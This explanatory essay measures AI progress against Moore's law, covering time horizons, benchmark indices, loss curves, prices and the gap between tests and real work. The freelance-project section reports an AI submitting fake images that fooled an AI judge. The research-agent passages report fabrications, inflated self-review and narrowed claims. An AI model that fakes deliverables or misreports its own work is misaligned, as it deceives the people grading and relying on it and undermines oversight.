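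AI progress can look exponential or linear, depending on the scale. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon is *α*/*β*. If *β* is the same for every model and the horizon doubles at regular intervals, *α* rises by the same amount each year, so a chart of *α* would show a straight line rather than an exponential curve like that of Moore's law. For the imaginary model above, a tenfold longer horizon is the same improvement as completing 88% of the two-hour tasks instead of half of them.

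Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A claim that AI is improving exponentially, or slowing down, needs such a measure. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. If he is right, it is meaningless to say that AI capability in general is growing seven times faster than chips did.

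Moore's law describes how much cheaper and faster work such as addition became after the early computers, whereas a time horizon describes how long and varied a job a machine can finish without going wrong. ENIAC, an American electronic computer finished in 1945, could perform about 5,000 additions a second. A person who needs seven seconds for each addition would take four years without a break to match an hour of its work, so the computer's time horizon for addition was already years long in 1945.

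The horizon, or the length of software task that AI can complete, has clearly grown from minutes to more than a day since 2023, and chips have no comparable record. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach any given length only 3.3 doublings later than the chart implies, which is one year at the current pace.

### Few long tasks and guessed human times

The most common objection to METR's figures is that they depend on very little evidence about long tasks. The January revision includes 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian count estimated times for 29% of all 228 tasks.

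METR's time-horizon estimates have wide error bars. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the model had completed nearly all the tasks and the remaining ones could hardly distinguish one strong model from another. She still concluded that her January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of the year had been much too low. But METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to that forecast, although it comes from harder tasks.

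Choices in the analysis affect the results more as models approach the limit of the tests. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of time horizons by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones.

On 29 November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the most direct test of whether these problems undermine the trend. METR treats each human time as exact, whereas this analysis allowed for the uncertainty that comes from having only a few attempts, for the people who failed, and for the tasks whose times METR had to guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because leaving out people who gave up or got it wrong makes tasks look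 quicker than they are. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short.

At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. Forecasters can therefore rely more on the doubling time than on any claim that a model "can do 27-hour tasks". ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change the doubling time, but he needed more data from METR to test for it. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the trend would understate AI's progress.

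A stable doubling time in the past is not evidence that the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different curves to the revised data. The curves fit past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers a plain exponential to a curve that levels off, arguing that growth has shown no sign of slowing. This is a reasonable description of the data, but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, as it did with computer ownership.

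Another possible defence of the trend is that it appears in other kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons also grew exponentially in other domains, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though their absolute lengths were very different. In a discussion at Transformer, an online publication about AI, a critic of METR replied that these measurements share the faults of the original: many of their human times are guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. The critic is right that twenty tests with the same bias aren't twenty independent confirmations. Measures that don't use human time at all are a better check on whether the trend is real.

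### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. This puts a strong model from 2026 and a weak one from 2023 on the same scale even if nobody ran them on the same test. The drawback, Nguyen and Fithian note, is that an ECI point has no everyday meaning. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, released 14 months later, a score of 150.

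Epoch reported in December 2025 that the best score on the index had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year since then. This acceleration came at about the same time as the change in METR's data, though the index does not rely on how long tasks take people. It also came shortly before OpenAI released the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

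Epoch AI later tested four measures for acceleration. It found a speed-up on three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, where models have no outside tools. The WeirdML V2 data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could have missed a real acceleration. Still, the pattern fits companies' focus on training models for work that a computer can grade. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

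The pace may have changed a second time since October 2025, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The evidence included scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart of those scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a single large step when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Progress got faster in both readings, but they differ in how much of the gain came all at once. Scores from a few more models would probably show which reading fits better.

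### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, and pretraining loss measures how poorly the model then predicts text it has not seen. A low loss means the model gave a high probability to the words that came next.

Companies had treated their models' pretraining losses as trade secrets. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal that companies agree to limit the pace of development. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text grew by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

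The steep part of the curve covers less than a year. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so some of the improvement could come from training on more text like it, which would help less with other subjects.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with the curve for his company's models. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also showed loss falling over time. The curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology press report. The November model has a much lower loss than those before it, and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes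 Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

Kaplan's main point was that loss misses much of what makes recent models better. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. The following figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, and use Anthropic's version of the ECI.

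| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four but scored lower than both reasoning models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as each other, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

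This explains why the two kinds of trend show progress speeding up at different times. The trends in time horizons and the ECI became steeper in 2024, when reinforcement learning was producing large gains and loss was hardly moving. Loss started to fall quickly only in February 2026. METR's doubling time has not become seven times shorter since then, and there was no reason to expect it to, because nobody has found a fixed way to convert loss into the length of task a model can complete. The loss curves do provide evidence that pretraining is improving again, after GPT-4.5's modest results led many people to think it had few gains left.

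### The falling price of AI

Calculations and AI answers are measured in different units, but the rates at which their prices fall can be compared. In computing's best decade, costs fell 52% a year, so the same money bought about twice as much each year. Altman's figure for AI amounts to a fall of 90% a year.

Altman's company sells AI, but independent estimates of how fast prices are falling are at least as high as his. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The price per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. It halved about every 2.8 months, a fall of about 95% a year. In March 2025, Epoch AI did a similar analysis for several tests and levels of performance, and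 found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Even the slowest of these declines is more than four times the yearly gain in computing's best decade.

These falling prices partly overstate what users save. Reasoning models write far more text before they answer, so a task can cost more even when the price per token is lower. Developers may also tune small, cheap models to do well on old tests, and the first company to reach a given level of capability can charge a lot until rivals catch up.

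The cost of completing whole tasks has also fallen steeply. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of one set of visual puzzles in the ARC Prize Foundation's test, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% at $11.64 each, a nearly 390-fold drop. This is an extreme case because OpenAI had spent lavishly to get the first result, but it shows that the falling costs are not only a result of measuring cost per token.

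AI prices are clearly falling faster than computer prices have, but the AI record covers only about four years and the computing record more than sixty. Companies may also be selling some AI at a loss, in which case part of the fall is a subsidy that will end. The best model is still expensive, as the best computer used to be, so customers who always want the newest one save much less.

### The proofs of 2026

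Some recent results are hard to place on any of these charts. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium Prize" problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Another is to determine whether smooth flows under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can always continue or may "blow up", reaching infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

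The official statement of the problem allows an outside force, but the case without one is more natural. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved blow-up in that case too, in a heavily AI-assisted paper they released on 20 November. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, came the same month. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 as a statement about a function that determines how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

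METR's method starts by timing people who solve a problem, so it can't assign a length to these problems, which nobody had solved. If we guess that a proof would have taken people another 100 years of full-time work, its length would be about 200,000 hours. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have an hour and a half per problem. Going from there to 200,000 hours by September 2026 would take 17 doublings in 14 months, or one every 25 days. That would be a sudden jump far above METR's trend, but it depends entirely on the 100-year guess.

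The number of agents also matters. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do as much work as one agent running for 100 years. Repeated attempts can achieve a lot when a computer can check the answers. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and a long proof requires many steps to all be correct. But gradual improvement in each agent, combined with many agents and a reliable checker, can still produce a famous result that seems sudden. The public also sees no sign of the years when AI was getting closer, because an open problem is either solved or unsolved.

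For these reasons, the proofs are weak evidence that the underlying rate of progress has jumped, but better evidence that AI can take over a kind of thinking that earlier computers could not. Computers have contributed to famous proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to check nearly 2,000 cases of the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Appel and Haken devised the argument themselves, whereas AI agents did much of the work of finding the arguments in the 2026 proofs.

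How much of it the agents found is partly disputed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out an extremely difficult plan whose main idea came from people, which is closer to what Appel and Haken's computer did. The case without an outside force doesn't settle the question either, because mathematicians and AI worked on it together.

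## Do gains in tests carry over to real work?

In the 1990s, spreadsheets, games and payroll programs all ran faster on a faster computer, because all programs use the same few basic operations. The gains became less even once manufacturers added cores instead of speed, but test programs remained a fair guide to what buyers would get. The abilities of language models have no such common basis, so a model that improves at mathematics may be no better at working out what a client wants from a brochure. This is a problem for time horizons, because METR measures them mostly on software tasks that a computer can mark.

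### Why AI does better on tests

A task is verifiable if a computer can check the result quickly, for example by running a program through a set of tests. AI companies find such tasks easier to train on because something has to judge every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning. A computer can judge a program at almost no cost, but a person has to read a business plan to grade it, and a second reader may disagree. Testers like verifiable tasks for the same reason, so companies end up training hardest on the kind of work that benchmarks measure.

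*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two more reasons. Many benchmarks compare new models with old ones rather than with people, and companies sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark.

Code can also pass an automatic test and still be unusable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to make changes that open-source software projects had needed. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read a sample of its work and found none that a project could have accepted without further changes. Maintainers also want documentation and readable code, which the tests did not check.

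Real work is often vague as well as hard to check, and these are separate problems. A request to find out why sign-ups fell is vague because it relies on unwritten knowledge that everyone in the office shares, and a good employee might reply that sign-ups are the wrong thing to worry about. A request for a logo can be clear but still hard to check, because no program can check whether the client will like the result.

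### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished its researchers' tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
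|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages cover tasks with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching a training run for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. The second task is programming, supposedly AI's strongest area, so even describing AI as "good at programming" is too broad.

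An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains how the company judged success. An AI agent classified each session, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was unclear. This could overstate the agents' success rate, since a confusing session is more likely to have gone badly. The time a person would need for each task was also an estimate. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so the two reports are not directly comparable.

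The trend also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated work to three-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, although the agents are no better. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign. Such changes could also lower the success rate, because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder and vaguer work. OpenAI's September report described more delegation of higher-level tasks over the year, which suggests that the agents may have improved more than the success rates show.

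The researchers had mixed opinions. Those OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) used these data to attack the best-known charts of AI progress. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the time horizons that METR's trend would predict, then compared these with the models' real horizons inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizon was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

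He also compares both companies with the best models available on 1 September, which should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. By those estimates, agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are fairer because they compare each company's models with what the same models should be able to do.

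OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two October figures, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it is only a projection because it is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

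The check also shows that the gap depends heavily on the success rate used. METR's longest 50% horizon for a public model in November was 27 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's two hours and 13 minutes. The gap is much larger at 80% because the success rate at OpenAI declines slowly as tasks get longer, so agents there fail fairly often even on short tasks. Naam's choice of 80% is still reasonable, since an employer would not leave an assistant unsupervised if it failed half the time.

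One objection Naam answers is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. Converting its scores into time horizons adds error, and ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be 2.3 times too long. But dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by 2.3 still leaves a 14-fold gap, which this objection doesn't explain.

Others say Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's and made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its study of the company. METR confirms that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and quotes the company's explanation that this information could speed up other developers. Anthropic's agents may well do better at real work, but that would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models fall so far short of their own test results.

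A better objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, such as fixing a fault that isn't there, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Fitting the curve only to the possible tasks would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34, which would halve Naam's ratio.

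The meaning of "human time" could matter even more. Kwa, West and colleagues found in 2025, on a small sample, that newcomers to a project, like the people METR times, took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take". If that means one of OpenAI's own researchers, a task that takes them two hours and 13 minutes might take METR's testers 11 to 40 hours. That could account for the whole 12-fold gap at 50% success and most of the 33-fold gap at 80%.

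Naam is therefore right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean a company can hand an AI 27-hour jobs. His claim that the charts are wrong is weaker, because much of his ratio may come from timing people in two different ways.

### Designing tests and writing papers

METR has started to test judgement directly. In one task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues also asked models to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of these tests useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 earned a rating of "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Both can be true if "the bar" means competent work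 rather than a test that METR would want to run.

The CRUX project, whose members include the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, ran a larger trial of judgement. The team chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that an agent could not look up the answers. It gave the research question from each to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. The questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each paper, the system had six days and about $3,000 for computing, along with internet access and software that imitated peer review. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

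The AI's papers scored two and one out of six, which are clear rejections. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, describes the system as much better at engineering than at judgement. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote respectable literature reviews and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, and when its method failed, it narrowed its claims until they meant very little instead of going back. It also reviewed its own work too leniently.

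凤凰网's *智能的边界* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that the agents also stopped early, spending less than half their budget before handing in papers that were nowhere near ready. A person with four days and more than half the money left would probably have started again. One grader objected that the agents drew general conclusions from a few failed tests.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew their own solutions, which may have made them harsh on a different approach. Some researchers blame the software around the model and think stricter controls would fix part of the problem. In an earlier test by the Japanese company Sakana AI, one of three AI-written papers received high enough scores from ordinary reviewers to be accepted at a conference. Kapoor considers ordinary peer review unreliable, especially in AI, and researchers have more reason than a tired reviewer to check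 a rival version of their own study closely. Narayanan accepts that AI could soon overcome the weaknesses CRUX found.

Other trials have found a similar split. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents that spent 12 weeks doing research for 35 human laboratories. They wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. But they had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise reports rigorous research that still needed human guidance.

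AI-written research is not always rigorous. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and American national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 AI-written papers they assessed, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). None met all the criteria that scientists had set. Checking seems to work well when agents review each other's code in public, but much less well when each agent produces a finished paper alone.

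Agents also struggle with office work. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available points on average. A manager may still send back a report that earns two-thirds of the points. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the next month, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and found that none met the employee standard.

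### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives a more favourable picture. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, introduced it in October 2025. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth about $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and web development. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July 2026 results, says professionals need a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours to finish a project.

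An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges compare the product with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share they accept.

| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

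The best agent went from completing about six projects acceptably to about 99 in 13 months. The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which gives scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Only one model could do two-fifths of this work, so the index is not evidence that AI in general can.

The rise came partly from changes to the test as well as from better models. By July the testers had added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back until the work passed or the money ran out. Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, while the other models were limited to $50. The rise therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved. That hardly matters to a customer, since even $150 is a quarter of the average price of a project.

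The July test was also incomplete, because American export controls interrupted it after 218 projects. If Claude Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well above any other model's score.

The testers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. They tuned it on older models, but it then overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. GPT-5.5 once submitted fake pictures of a three-dimensional model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself. OpenAI also used an AI to classify its researchers' sessions. If newer agents fool that classifier more easily, part of the measured rise from 23% to 46% is not real, though the classifier was asked to look for evidence of what happened rather than to give an opinion of the work.

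Unlike programming tasks, these projects were not harder for AI when they took people longer. An agent might manage a long data-analysis job and fail at a short animation. A design firm therefore can't use time horizons from software to work out which of its jobs an AI could take on.

AI has improved very quickly at the freelance projects, which are real and hard to check automatically. This is evidence against the idea that AI improves only at work that can be marked automatically. But Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them with the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to define. The index contains almost none of that work, because the client for each project has already decided what to order and written it down.

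### Do people finish sooner?

Most people use AI as a helper, so another way to test its value is to time them with and without it. In July 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

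A capable AI agent can slow people down, but a moderate improvement in its success rate can make it save time instead. Suppose a programmer needs an hour for a task, and spends half an hour instructing an agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, the programmer does the task by hand. With a 40% success rate, the task takes 66 minutes on average, which is 10% longer than without AI. With a 70% success rate, it takes 48 minutes, which is 20% shorter than without AI.

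METR repeated the trial with newer tools in late 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished about 18% sooner with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% sooner, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The trial had also become hard to run because many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI and so did not submit them. This probably removed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thought the true gain was likely to be larger than its estimates.

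METR's next design avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The task was favourable because running time is easy to measure, but the result still shows that newer models help people more, at least when the goal is clear.

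### Is the gap widening?

The answer depends on whether the gap between tests and real work is a ratio or a delay. Drawing the same curve through OpenAI's March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, compared with two hours and 13 minutes in October. That horizon doubled about every five months, while METR's test horizons doubled every 3.6 months, so the ratio of METR's horizons to OpenAI's grew by nearly half in seven months. The projected 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's claim that reliable performance at OpenAI has improved far more slowly than the charts predict.

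The delay between tests and real work barely changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes on METR's tests in February 2025, 13 months before agents at OpenAI did so on real work. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, 14 months before the October figure. A steady delay also explains why the ratio of test horizons to real-work horizons grew. With a 14-month delay, the ratio is four if test horizons double every seven months, and it rises to about 15 if the doubling time shortens to 3.6 months.

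These estimates are based on four percentages from one company, whose researchers kept changing what they delegated. If OpenAI's figures for how long tasks take humans assume that its own staff do them, the true delay is shorter, but the gap would have changed in much the same way.

The gap between test results and real work is closing quickly for freelance projects with a clear brief. The trend is less clear for work that requires judgement, because the evidence consists of a few small tests graded by people. METR's ratings for test design rose within a year. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. For now, AI's performance on well-defined work seems to follow its test results by about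 a year, but nobody has shown that this holds for deciding what work to do.

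## What produces the gains, and how long can they continue?

In 1975 Gordon Moore listed the sources of past improvement in chips, estimated how much further each could go, and predicted that progress would slow. The same method suits AI, because several curves fit METR's past results equally well and we can't tell from those results alone which will continue. Most of the gains in AI come from four inputs: more computing during training, better algorithms, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and more computing each time someone uses a model.

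### The four inputs

| Input | Latest estimate of growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Fivefold a year since 2020 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Roughly threefold to sixfold a year |
| Reinforcement learning | No published rate, but steep from a very small start |
| Computing at the time of use | Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year |

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For leading language models, it doubles every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

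Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a method gets from a given amount of compute, and estimates of its growth vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies partly on a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated fourfold to eightfold from Meta's Llama models, but one of its ranges runs from no gain to tenfold.

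The effects of reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning taught models to reason at length before answering. Their combined effect is large. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models that don't reason have gained only six points a year. The difference may slightly overstate the effect, since companies had less reason to keep improving models that don't reason.

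The computing available for running AI models depends on how many chips exist and how well they run those models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. The first figure also accounts for chips' memory and the connections between chips.

### What a fixed improvement costs

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it. For pretraining loss, the usual form is

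*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Measurements that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 imply an *α* of about 0.15.

At that value, doubling the compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss, which is the part above *E*. Halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much compute. Each further reduction of the same size therefore takes more compute than the last.

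| Fall in reducible loss | Compute must grow | Time needed at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to 0.3 | 6.8-fold | 14 months |
| From 0.3 to 0.2 | 15-fold | 20 months |
| From 0.2 to 0.1 | 102-fold | 34 months |

Test scores follow a similar pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds). At that rate, a model that scores 50% would score 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with 100 times and 91% with 1,000 times.

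The same analysis attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Algorithmic progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over about two years, while the compute used for the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold. Better methods mattered far more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

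These figures probably overstate compute's contribution. Compute in the sample grew 5,000-fold in two years, far faster than Epoch's figure of fivefold a year, so the early part of the sample must have lacked the largest models of its time. The data also end in March 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the top model, so they miss most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

Compute and algorithms may not be separate inputs. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations saved a constant proportion, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

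The advantage of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, grew with scale. Compared with an older design, the LSTM, it needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The switch to transformers, together with a better rule for balancing model size against data, made up 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so the exact share is doubtful. But if the main innovations help only at large scale, algorithmic progress will slow when growth in compute slows.

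### Mostly more money

Moore's law made computing cheaper, so customers could spend the same amount each year and keep getting more of it. AI training has also benefited from cheaper computing, but the compute it uses has grown mainly because companies spend more.

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate. Part of the extra cost comes from training runs, which Epoch AI says have grown 1.4 times longer each year. A run that lasts 1.4 times as long costs about 1.4 times as much, which leaves a 2.5-fold annual rise in spending per day of training.

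| Source of growth in training compute | Yearly factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More spending per day of training | 2.5 | 56% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 20% |
| Cheaper computing | 1.49 | 24% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the factors, because the factors multiply. They are approximate, since the price figures start in 2023 and the others in 2020. In an older breakdown by Epoch AI, which counts chips instead of dollars, about two-fifths of the growth since 2018 came from using more chips, a third from longer runs and just over a quarter from faster chips.

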